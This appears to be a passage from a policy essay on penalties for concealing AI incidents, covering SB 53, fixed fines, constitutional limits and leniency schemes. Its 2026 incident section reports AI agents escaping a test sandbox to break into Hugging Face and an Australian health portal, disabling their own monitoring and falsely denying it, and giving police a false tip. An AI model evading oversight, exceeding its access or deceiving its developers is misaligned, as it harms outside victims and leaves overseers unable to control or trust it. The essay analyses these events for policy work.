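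Those summaries make it somewhat easier for a regulator to tell an uneventful quarter from a concealed incident. A regulator can notice a missing summary as easily as a missing water report. A developer hiding an incident would also have to keep writing summaries that conceal it, and each misleading one could be a further violation.

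## AI incidents in 2026: what was reported and what regulators did

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and by July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. The year's incidents are the first real evidence on whether developers report such events and whether officials punish them. Because the fines in force were small and discretionary, the incidents can't show directly what a large fixed fine would do, but we can still see where enforcement failed in each case and whether a larger fine would have helped.

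### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. According to City & State PA (2026), the models found a way out and got into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026, Associated Press) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part and that the attack lasted about two and a half days.

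OpenAI says it learned of the hack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It announced the incident on 21 July, although SB 53 did not require it to. The state said the hack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Because nobody was hurt, only the deception category comes close, since agents that escape a sandbox are getting around their developer's controls. But that category applies only if the agents also deceived the developer.

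A larger fine for failing to report would have made no difference, because OpenAI was not required to report anything. Widening the definition of a reportable incident would not have led to an earlier report either, since the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. Once Hugging Face knew, OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret. In the reporting model, the chance of discovery was already close to 100%, and at that level even a small penalty for not reporting is enough to make a developer report.

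Heavier penalties might have made a difference before the attack. The state alleges that for weeks beforehand, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's computers. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes a breakout that lasted months. A company that faced a large daily fine for leaving its tests unmonitored would have had a good reason to investigate. SB 53 penalises that failure only if the company's own framework promised the monitoring, and then by at most $1 million.

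### The Australian Medicare portal

A month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

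OpenAI may not have known about the Australian breach in June. California's lawyers list an intrusion into "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information" among the attacks that OpenAI and others identified after the one on Hugging Face. If that intrusion was the Australian breach, nobody noticed it for at least the first month of the three-month gap, and it then took up to two months for anyone to tell the Australians.

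A penalty for late reporting could have shortened only the second period. SB 53 did not cover the breach unless somebody was injured. Data breach laws don't help much either, because they generally require the organisation that holds the data to give notice, and in this case that was the victim.

Suppose that a law like New York's had covered the breach, and that OpenAI identified it on 10 August and told the Australian government on 20 September (both dates are invented). The report would have been due on 13 August, so it would have been 38 days late. New York's cap would limit the fine to $1 million for a first violation, if a court counted the delay as one violation. A minimum fine of $1 million a day would bring the total to at least $38 million. Of all the year's cases, a large daily fine would probably have helped most in this one, provided the law covered the event and the clock started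 at discovery. If the clock had started in June, OpenAI would have owed tens of millions more for weeks before it knew of the breach.

### What OpenAI published, and what it may not have

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported that OpenAI said on 30 September it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations. The state's complaint says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

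These figures measure different things, because one case can affect several organisations and some losses of control may have affected nobody outside OpenAI. Still, the published cases look like a selection made by OpenAI.

OpenAI volunteered information that it had no clear duty to publish, which opponents of heavy penalties could cite as an example of openness under weak fines. But by then OpenAI had other reasons to disclose it, because the chance of discovery had risen even though the fine had not. A coalition of 15 states had demanded answers, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research were taking part in reviews of the Hugging Face incident. Any of the affected organisations might also have found traces of the agents in its own records.

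That chance also depends on the company's staff. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One said they had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood during the reviews. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Other employees will have noticed the firings, whoever is right. SB 53 protects covered staff who warn the authorities or the right people inside the company, but not those who warn an outside evaluator.

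The case that best fits California's definition came to light in October, when OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The deception targeted OpenAI's own monitoring and happened outside a test, so the remaining question under the definition is whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

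OpenAI may have reported the event to the state, but the public can't see such reports, and the first anonymised summary is not due until January. So nobody outside the company and the government can tell whether the duty to report worked for the one event the law most plausibly covers.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's, according to Constantin. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four advocacy groups, mentions an Anthropic model that gave Philadelphia police a false tip in an unsolved murder, and another that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

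Nearly all the known cases involve either an outside victim or a developer that chose to disclose the incident. If a model deceived its own developer and the company kept quiet, there would be no outside victim to notice it and no public record. The 2026 cases therefore can't show how often companies conceal incidents. They also can't show whether higher fines would have led to more or less disclosure, because every company faced the same low fines.

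### California sues under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta pursued OpenAI under existing law. His office announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on the company on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI's announcement, Bonta sued the company in San Francisco. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and endangering people by testing dangerous models without enough oversight. He is seeking civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

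OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that every major AI lab had identified the same problem and that the suit appeared to single OpenAI out. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part, because a claim under the unfair competition law can rest on a breach of another statute. Two of the allegations closely resemble breaches of SB 53's duties. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, much as a developer can breach its framework, and that it made misleading statements about safety.

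The prosecutors in Bjerk's study picked a different charge because the penalty for the obvious one was too harsh. Bonta had the opposite problem because SB 53's penalty clause allows only a fine of up to $1 million per violation, whereas the older laws let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. If all 80 losses of control had been reportable, OpenAI had hidden every one, and a court had imposed the maximum fine each time, the total would have been $80 million, about 14 hours of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year.

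A much larger fine might well have made SB 53 worth using, at least for OpenAI's alleged breaches of its own policies, which can be violations even if no one is injured. But it would not have let the state order changes, which seems to be what Bonta most wanted.

A fixed fine could also have made the investigation harder. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to describe "the full universe of incidents known to the company". It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, an allegation also reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI has not answered these allegations in court. If a company will fight a subpoena when the fine is small, it has more reason to fight when each incident it reveals adds a fixed sum that nobody can reduce.

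The state also needs evidence. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require developers to report incidents but not to keep particular evidence or carry out a particular investigation afterwards. An attorney general could learn from a report that an agent had disabled its monitoring, then find that the logs no longer existed. Raising the fine for the incident would make keeping those logs riskier for the developer. A duty to preserve them, with its own penalty, would address the problem more directly.

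California had enough staff to bring this case, and the complaint lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta. We can infer little from that about how the state would handle a steady flow of less famous incidents.

Other developers could draw different lessons from Bonta's suit. OpenAI had published 19 of its own cases before California sued it, and the state's lawyers used some of its admissions against it. A cautious lawyer at a rival firm might conclude that publishing is risky. But OpenAI was also responsible for the most serious known attack, and would probably have ended up in court even if it had said very little.

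The four advocacy groups had filed a separate suit on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They also used the unfair competition law, but asked for court orders instead of money. The federal government has mostly relied on cooperation. Duball reports that developers committed to more internal oversight and independent audits under a nonbinding White House framework, although press reports in late September also described a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and other companies.

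### Penalties under the AI laws themselves

By early December 2026, there was no known penalty under SB 53, and no public sign that the attorney general had asked a court for one. The most likely early test of the law was an allegation that did not depend on an incident. Early in the year, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It is unclear whether the attorney general looked into the claim.

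The facts in that dispute were largely public, and the argument was about what a sentence meant. Neither the definition of an incident nor OpenAI's knowledge was an obstacle. Under a strict-liability floor of $1 million a day, a model that stayed on sale for six months would have cost OpenAI about $180 million if a court rejected its reading. An attorney general might hesitate to bring such a case, and a developer would write a vaguer framework. A flexible fine would let the state win a small sum and settle what the sentence meant, which would help anyone writing a later framework.

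The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and it must give a company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before fining it. There is no public sign of a fine as of December, but four months is too short to tell whether the Commission is reluctant to impose one.

### Changing what counts as an incident

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August, a month after it announced the hack, it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin calls it the first major AI lab to ask for changes. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The changes Constantin describes do not include a bigger fine.

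The proposed definition of an incident covered only conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI used a wider test for its September notices, which also went to organisations whose online services its agents might have made less available, or whose websites they had harmed in other ways.

The table applies three definitions to the year's incidents. The third column is based on a rule like the FRONTIER Act's, which would make a loss of control reportable even if nobody was hurt. Apart from the state's decision on Hugging Face, the entries are interpretations of the texts, and a court might disagree.

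| Incident | SB 53 now | OpenAI's proposal | Loss of control without injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Australian Medicare portal | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents disable its monitoring | Possibly, as deception | No | Probably |
| OpenAI's agents gain administrator access to its own systems | Possibly, as deception | No | Probably |
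| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | No | No | Unclear |

The fourth row comes from California's complaint, which alleges that swarms of experimental agents compromised critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI's definition excludes that attack and the disabled monitoring because neither had an outside victim. Incidents without an outside victim are also the easiest for a company to hide, so a reporting duty would add the most information about them.

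The governor, Gavin Newsom, had by then ordered a wider review. An executive order of 18 September asked state agencies for recommendations on independent checks, emergency shutdown and broader incident reporting, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. The result appeared two months later. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists its main proposals:

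- the state, instead of the companies, would set baseline safety standards;
- independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment;
- developers would report more kinds of safety incident;
- the state could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency;
- the state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

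None of these is about the size of a fine. The experts Newsom consulted evidently saw the main problems as what the law covers, who checks compliance, and what the state can do in an emergency. State-set standards would also weaken one objection to heavy penalties, because companies can't avoid a fine by promising less if they don't write their own rules.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53 led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was published eight days before Newsom's announcement. The title describes the approach, in which the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check what they say. On this view, the law's main job for now is to produce information for later rules. The study concludes that California must make sure the government receives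 enough information about serious incidents, and it treats how the state sorts incident reports as one of the choices that will shape the system for years. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI, and one now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports.

Sorting reports will become harder if the definition widens. OpenAI alone admitted to more than 80 losses of control in testing, and the advocacy groups' complaint cites reports that developers were investigating thousands of such events. Many would be trivial. If officials had to collect a penalty for each late report, the attorney general's office could end up pursuing small violations while a serious one waited, as happened with California's water boards. Without mandatory penalties, the office could concentrate on the few serious cases, but it would need staff with the technical knowledge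 to recognise them.

Outside auditors could do some of that work, though not soon. California enacted two auditing laws in 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved verifiers, and the criteria for approving them are due in May 2027. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor or verifier, as Moses notes.

California's legislative year ended with the governor's signing deadline on 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In mid-November, wider reporting was still only a recommendation. California bills normally take effect the following January, so a new definition passed in 2027 would apply from 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators agreed to treat it as urgent. Until then, a developer could leave another escape like July's unreported without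 breaking SB 53, if nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive the developer.

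## Would a huge fixed fine survive in court, and would a government collect it?

No court has yet had to enforce a minimum penalty like the Senate bill's. But American judges have handled mandatory penalties that grew to billions of dollars, mostly in cases of fraud against government health programmes. Prosecutors have also spent more than two decades arguing over how hard to punish a company whose collapse would hurt other people.

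### The constitutional limits

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "excessive fines", and the Supreme Court set out the test in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it, as travellers must for anything over $10,000. The money was legal, he was taking it abroad to repay a debt, and his failure to report it deprived the government only of the information that it was leaving. Federal law required the court to confiscate all of it. By five votes to four, the justices held that a fine is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence, and that this one was.

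That offence resembles the ones in the frontier AI laws, which mostly punish companies for not telling the government something. A developer that reported an incident two days late could argue that the state had lost very little. A developer that hid a loss of control would have a much weaker argument, because officials might have used the information to prevent the next one. The justices also said that legislatures have the first say on punishment and that courts can't measure precisely how serious an offence is, so a fine doesn't have to match the offence closely.

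The Supreme Court declined in 1989 to decide whether the clause protects companies, and the question is technically still open. Lower courts often apply the clause to companies without discussing the point. Colorado's Supreme Court held in 2019 that it does cover companies, in a case where the state had fined a motel company $841,200 for going years without workers' compensation insurance. The court also told judges to weigh each day's fine, not the total, against the offence. Under that approach, a daily minimum doesn't become excessive just because a company let the violation run for a year.

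Companies can also argue that a fine violates due process. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain and Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), a railway had charged a passenger 66 cents too much, and Arkansas law set a penalty of $50 to $300. The Supreme Court upheld an award of $75, about 114 times the overcharge. A statutory penalty violates due process only if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". The legislature may consider the public's interest in making every railway obey, as well as the passenger's loss, when it sets the amount.

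### Mandatory penalties for false claims

The False Claims Act is the best test of these limits. A company that knowingly cheats a federal programme owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for every false claim, however small. By 2025 the minimum penalty was $13,946 per claim, according to Mondaq, and the statute does not let judges go lower. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

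The figures for the four cases in the table come from the Eleventh Circuit's *Yates v. Pinellas Hematology & Oncology, P.A.* (2021), Jones Day's *Eleventh Circuit Holds Excessive Fines Clause Applies to Penalties* (2022), the Eighth Circuit's *Stephen Grant v. Steven Zorn* (2024) and Mintz's *Qui Tam Quandaries* (2026).

| Case | False claims | Government's loss | Minimum penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
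| Yates (2021) | 214 | $755.54 | $1.18 million | Appeals court upheld the minimum |
| Zorn (2024) | 1,050 | $86,332 | $7.7 million | Appeals court ordered a much lower sum |
| Taylor (2025) | 21,844 | $2.75 million | About $300 million | Trial judge imposed $8.26 million |
| Omnicare (2025) | Over 3.3 million | $135.6 million | $26.9 billion | Government asked for $542 million, and the judge agreed |

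The ratio of penalty to loss doesn't explain these results. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the penalty in Yates, which had by far the highest ratio, more than 1,500 to one. That penalty was also the smallest in dollars, and the Eleventh Circuit is unusually deferential to any penalty within the range Congress set.

Zorn concerned an Iowa sleep clinic that had overbilled for new patients. The trial judge had already cut the penalty to $6.5 million, but the appeals court wanted a single-digit multiple of the government's compensatory damages, or less than about $2.3 million. It reasoned that the clinic had caused a modest financial loss and endangered nobody. The court had upheld larger multiples in earlier cases where defendants showed indifference to other people's health or safety.

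One of the three judges would have raised the penalty to the statutory minimum. The Department of Justice took a similar view in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2025). Courts limit punitive damages partly because juries can surprise a defendant with an arbitrary sum, whereas anyone can read a statutory minimum beforehand. This difference is a good argument for fixed penalties in general. The department still advised the Supreme Court not to take the case yet.

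Deliberate wrongdoing seems to matter a great deal to whether courts allow huge penalties. In 2025 an Alabama federal judge imposed $411.5 million in penalties on a business that had caused a loss of about $2.1 million. The judge noted that the defendants had pleaded guilty to fraud over the same conduct. The law is still unsettled. Taylor is on appeal, and in March 2026 another appeals court was due to hear a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary's challenge to $1.28 billion in penalties, according to Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* (2026).

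An AI case would be harder to judge because a breach of a reporting duty may cause no measurable loss. Prosecutors would want to count the catastrophe that could have followed. The Supreme Court allowed something similar in 1993, when it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss, partly because the scheme could have done far more harm. But in Zorn the Eighth Circuit refused to "let the imagination run wild" about injuries that were only theoretically possible, and a court could easily respond the same way to a one-in-a-million chance of disaster.

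A single-digit limit also conflicts with Becker's formula, which sets the fine at the harm divided by the chance of paying it. A fine of nine times the harm is large enough only if that chance is at least one in nine. For a well-hidden incident with a 2% chance of discovery, the formula gives a fine of 50 times the harm, which a court following Zorn would probably reject unless the company had endangered people.

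A minimum fine of $1 million a day would probably survive in court against a large developer that knowingly concealed a dangerous incident. It could easily fail against a small one that withheld a file in good faith, especially where courts consider ability to pay, as the Eighth Circuit does. A sensible judge with full discretion might reach the same results, but with a fixed minimum, the small developer would first have to win a constitutional argument.

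### Juries, agencies and the number of days

In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a defendant facing federal civil penalties has a right to a jury on liability. A judge may set the amount, or Congress may fix it in advance, so a fixed amount doesn't violate the right to a jury.

In 2012 the Supreme Court held, in a case against the gas company Southern Union, that juries must find any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine. The company had faced up to $50,000 for each day it stored mercury without a permit. Prosecutors calculated a maximum of $38.1 million for 762 days, but the jury had never decided how many days the violation lasted. If courts read the fine in S. 2938 as criminal, prosecutors would probably have to prove each extra day beyond reasonable doubt, and jurors who thought the total absurd could find fewer days.

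Congress might prefer to let the Department of Energy impose the fine itself. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission from imposing penalties for securities fraud in its own hearings, because the defendant was entitled to a jury trial. On 4 June 2026, in *FCC v. AT&T*, the Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) system for imposing fines by eight votes to one. The FCC had fined AT&T $57 million and Verizon $47 million over their handling of customers' location data.

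The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Federal Communications Commission's orders, by contrast, don't bind anyone. A company can refuse to pay, and owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins a fresh jury trial. Interest doesn't accrue in the meantime, and the commission can't hold the unpaid fine against the company.

An AI regulator could safely copy this model, but doing so would lose much of the certainty that a fixed penalty is meant to provide. A developer could ignore a $365 million order and wait for a lawsuit that might never come. State attorneys general avoid the problem because they already go to court, and the federal right to a civil jury doesn't bind state courts.

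### Proportionality in Europe

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids penalties that are disproportionate to the offence, and the AI Act also requires fines to be proportionate. In *Maksimovic* (2019), the Court of Justice ruled against an Austrian law that set a minimum fine for each foreign worker whose employment papers were missing, with no limit on the total. The judges objected to the combination of these fines with two other rules, which charged companies a share of the costs if they lost an appeal and allowed unpaid fines to become prison terms.

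The court accepted a fixed rate in Billerud, where the EU's own legislation set a penalty that rose with each missing allowance. A member state's minimum AI fine would be more likely to survive in court if the state also capped the total.

### How a modest floor becomes billions

The total owed under a fixed penalty can depend heavily on how courts count violations, as a case against the hamburger chain White Castle shows. Its employees scanned their fingerprints to use the company's computers. Illinois's biometric privacy law lets people sue companies that collect such data without proper consent, and it sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation.

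White Castle estimated that it could owe 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. The court suggested that judges could award less and asked the legislature to revisit the law. White Castle later settled for about $9.4 million. In August 2024 Illinois amended the law so that repeated scans of one person count as a single violation. At $1,000 a person, the potential liability for 9,500 workers would have been $9.5 million.

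The same thing could happen under an AI law with a minimum daily penalty. If a law had required OpenAI to report 80 of its losses of control and the company had reported them all thirty days late, a minimum of $1 million a day would come to $30 million if a court treated the delay as one violation, or $2.4 billion if it counted each incident separately. A daily minimum therefore doesn't fix the total penalty unless the law also says how to count violations.

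Governments often avoid such totals by asking for less. In the Omnicare case, where a pharmacy company had billed for drugs without valid prescriptions, the Justice Department asked for about 2% of the $26.9 billion minimum. The judge called the full amount "astronomical", according to Healthcare Dive, and thought the sum requested was probably close to the constitutional limit. Sidley's *Fifth Circuit Concurrence Finds FCA’s Qui Tam Device Unconstitutional* (2025) reports that whistleblowers in another case accepted $21.8 million, though they were entitled to at least $64 million, rather than have a constitutional fight.

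Most cases end before a judge applies the minimum. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a longstanding Justice Department policy of not seeking per-claim penalties in settlements, to encourage companies to cooperate, although the department departed from it this year in a case about diversity programmes. For most companies, then, the mandatory penalty is a reason to settle, and it has served the government well in that role even though not every company pays it.

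### What prosecutors learned from Arthur Andersen

In March 2002 the Justice Department indicted Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, for obstructing justice by shredding documents about its client Enron. A jury convicted the firm in June. The fine was only $500,000, but federal rules bar convicted felons from auditing public companies. Andersen gave up that work, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other jobs. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions.

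In *Too Big to Jail* (2014), the legal scholar Brandon Garrett treats the case as a turning point, after which prosecutors increasingly made agreements in which a company pays, promises reforms and avoids a conviction. Garrett collected more than 250 such agreements from 2001 to 2012, and in about two-thirds of them the government charged no individual employees. In 2013 the attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had become so large that prosecuting them was difficult, because charges could damage the economy. He later said that no bank was too big to prosecute.

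But Andersen's collapse may be a poor guide to what a conviction does to other companies. Clients had begun leaving over Enron before the indictment, and an audit firm depends heavily on its reputation. Gabriel Markoff, a lawyer, examined the publicly traded companies convicted of federal crimes between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. His evidence is useful, but prosecutors choose whom to charge and may have offered agreements instead to the companies most likely to collapse.

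BNP Paribas, a French bank, pleaded guilty in 2014 to breaking US sanctions and agreed to pay $8.9 billion. The bank survived, partly because regulators let it keep its US licences. So prosecutors will punish a very large company when they can control the consequences. The automatic ban on auditing did more to destroy Andersen than the fine did.

### Developers that governments need, and developers that can't pay

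A government deciding whether to collect a ruinous fine from a leading AI developer would face a harder version of Holder's problem. Government agencies rely on the company's models, other companies may have lent it money or built data centres for it, and officials may fear giving a foreign rival an advantage. These concerns would matter little for a fine of $1 million, or even $365 million for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. They would matter at the $5 billion that Becker's formula gave earlier for a hidden theft of model weights, and much more if a counting rule produced a fine of $29 billion.

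Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily have survived a sudden liability of $20 billion on their mid-2025 finances. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived only with investors' money. OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion that year and now has almost four times that revenue, so the list has already changed. Trout also doubts that the threat of insolvency is what mainly distorts these companies' choices, and asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash.

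The Omnicare case is an example of collecting from an insolvent company. A former pharmacist sued Omnicare in 2015, and ten years later the judge entered a judgment of $948.8 million, including tripled damages. Omnicare then filed for bankruptcy, reporting assets of at least $100 million and debts of at least $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *CVS's Omnicare Files Bankruptcy After $949 Million Judgment* (2025). The proposed settlement guarantees the government at least $440 million, according to Goodwin's *DOJ, Omnicare, and CVS Reach Settlement Over Decade-Long False Claims Act Dispute* (2026). The guaranteed amount is less than half of the judgment and about 1.6% of what the False Claims Act strictly required.

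The government got that much partly because Omnicare had a rich parent, CVS, which agreed to pay $130 million at once and cover any shortfall. An independent AI start-up has no such parent. Its most valuable asset might be its model weights, which a bankruptcy court could sell to pay creditors. If the staff who kept the model under control had left by then, collecting a safety fine could make the technology less safe.

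### Suspending the model instead

A government could instead order a developer to stop running or developing a dangerous model until it fixes the problem, as the FRONTIER Act and the California governor's proposals would allow in an emergency.

Unlike a huge fine, a suspension removes the danger directly, and the government doesn't have to collect anything. The company can end it by complying, so an official who orders one doesn't have to choose between ruining the company and forgiving it. The Excessive Fines Clause, which limits punishments, normally wouldn't apply to an order meant to prevent harm, and judges can generally grant injunctions without a jury. A developer could still ask a court to block the order, perhaps within days.

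But suspension isn't necessarily milder than a fine. If one model brings in 40% of a developer's $50 billion in annual revenue, taking it offline costs about $55 million a day in sales, 55 times the Senate bill's minimum. Customers lose the service too, so an official might hesitate for the same reasons officials hesitate to punish large banks.

In the case of Boeing's 737 MAX, the U.S. government was evidently willing to impose a far greater loss through a safety order than through a fine. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the plane for 20 months, which cost Boeing billions of dollars, while the Justice Department settled a related criminal charge in 2021 with a $243.6 million penalty and an agreement to defer prosecution. However, the FAA grounded the plane only after a second crash had brought the death toll to 346 and regulators in other countries had acted.

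Orders to suspend work are more credible when they are narrow. When BNP Paribas pleaded guilty, New York's financial regulator suspended part of the bank's dollar-clearing business for a year, which hurt the offending departments without closing the bank. An AI regulator could suspend one kind of test, or the internal use of one model. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so no customers would have lost a service if the state had halted work on it.

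An order like that still needs a penalty in case the company ignores it. A large daily fine is much easier to defend for ignoring such an order than for filing a report late, because the company knows which day the order took effect and what it has to do to comply. Detecting a violation is harder than defending the fine. Anyone can see whether a public model is offline, but to check that a developer has stopped running an unreleased one, a regulator would need access to the company's computers or an employee willing to talk.

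## Fixing some parts of the penalty and leaving others to judgment

A legislature can fix some parts of a penalty and leave others to officials' judgment. Officials have applied fixed penalties most consistently when the facts were easy to check, and have looked for ways around them when the people penalized seemed honest. This suggests fixing the parts a company needs to predict when it decides whether to report an incident, and letting officials decide the parts that depend on the incident's details.

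### A fixed price for silence

A law could set one large fine for knowingly hiding an incident and let a judge choose any sum, including nothing, for the faults that an honest report reveals. This widens the gap between the two penalties, and in the reporting formula that gap is the reason companies come forward. A fixed fine also suits concealment better than it suits the faults themselves, because cases of concealment are much more alike. An agent's escape may result from one engineer's typing error or from months of ignored warnings, and the right fines for those are far apart.

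American consumer law punishes companies for failing to report a danger separately from the underlying fault. A company that learns its product may be dangerous has 24 hours to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Gree, a Chinese manufacturer, was late to report that dehumidifiers it had sold could overheat and catch fire. It paid a civil penalty of $15.45 million in 2016, then agreed in 2021 to pay $91 million to settle criminal charges of failing to report. In 2023 a jury convicted two American executives of the same offence. No statute fixed those sums in advance, so the case supports a separate penalty for failing to report but doesn't show that the penalty should be fixed.

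The word "knowingly" is the weak point, because the government has to prove what the company knew, and staff who fear a huge automatic fine may avoid writing down their conclusions. New York's law starts its clock when a company has a reasonable belief, which is easier to prove but would expose companies to the full fine over honest disagreements. A legislature could use both tests, with a fixed fine for a company that knew and a discretionary one for a company that should have known.

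A legislature could also set a daily fine that stops when the company reports. The US tax code similarly adds 5% of the unpaid tax for each month a return is late, up to 25%, and the Internal Revenue Service can excuse anyone with reasonable cause. That works almost automatically because everyone knows the filing date. With an AI incident, the company and the regulator would argue over when the company found out.

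A growing daily penalty can discourage a company that has already hidden something from confessing, and a discount for confessing could prevent this. Suppose a developer has kept quiet for a year at $1 million a day and could stay silent for two more years. Without a discount, confessing would cost less on average than staying silent only if the chance of discovery were above 33%. Cancelling 90% of the accumulated penalty would lower that threshold to about 3%. But the discount would also weaken the pressure to report on the first day, because a company that expected to confess eventually would pay only $100,000 for each extra day it waited.

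Companies might also file a vague notice just to stop the charge. The law could accept a short first report and require more detailed reports as the company learns more. The charge would restart if the company missed a later deadline.

### Leniency a company can count on

Amnesty for cartels brought in far more confessions after the Justice Department made it automatic. In May 2025, the department's Criminal Division made a similar change for other corporate crimes by revising its policy on voluntary self-disclosure. Prosecutors had previously applied a presumption against charging companies that came forward. Under the revised policy, the division committed to not prosecuting a company that disclosed misconduct voluntarily, cooperated fully and fixed the problem promptly, as long as there were no aggravating circumstances. The company still had to give up its profits from the misconduct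 and compensate victims.

The revision also covered companies that narrowly missed those conditions, for example because the department already knew about the misconduct when they came forward in good faith. These companies could expect an agreement not to prosecute, lasting less than three years, and a fine 75% below the bottom of the usual range. Other companies could get a reduction of at most 50%. A company that received an internal complaint from a whistleblower could still qualify if it reported the misconduct within 120 days, even if the whistleblower had gone to the government first.

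Fixing terms like these lets a lawyer estimate the penalty before advising a client. But prosecutors decided what counted as "aggravating circumstances", which included the seriousness of the offence and the harm it caused. An AI company with a minor incident would be fairly safe, while one with a grave incident, whose report the government needs most, would depend on prosecutors' judgment. The commitment was also a policy and not a statute, so the department could change it, and it did not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

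A legislature can give a stronger guarantee by restricting what the government may do with a report. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed this in the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Developers designated by the Secretary of Commerce would have seven days to report once they knew, or reasonably believed, that a model had tried to evade oversight, deceive its operators or gain unauthorised access to systems. The duty would also cover near misses in which only luck or an outsider prevented serious harm.

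No one could use the report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to bring an enforcement action. The government could still act on a report to prevent a danger to the public or to enforce the reporting duty. Anyone could sue over the underlying incident using evidence from another source. Logs that existed before the report would therefore stay available, although lawyers would argue over whether a subpoena that followed a report was independent of it.

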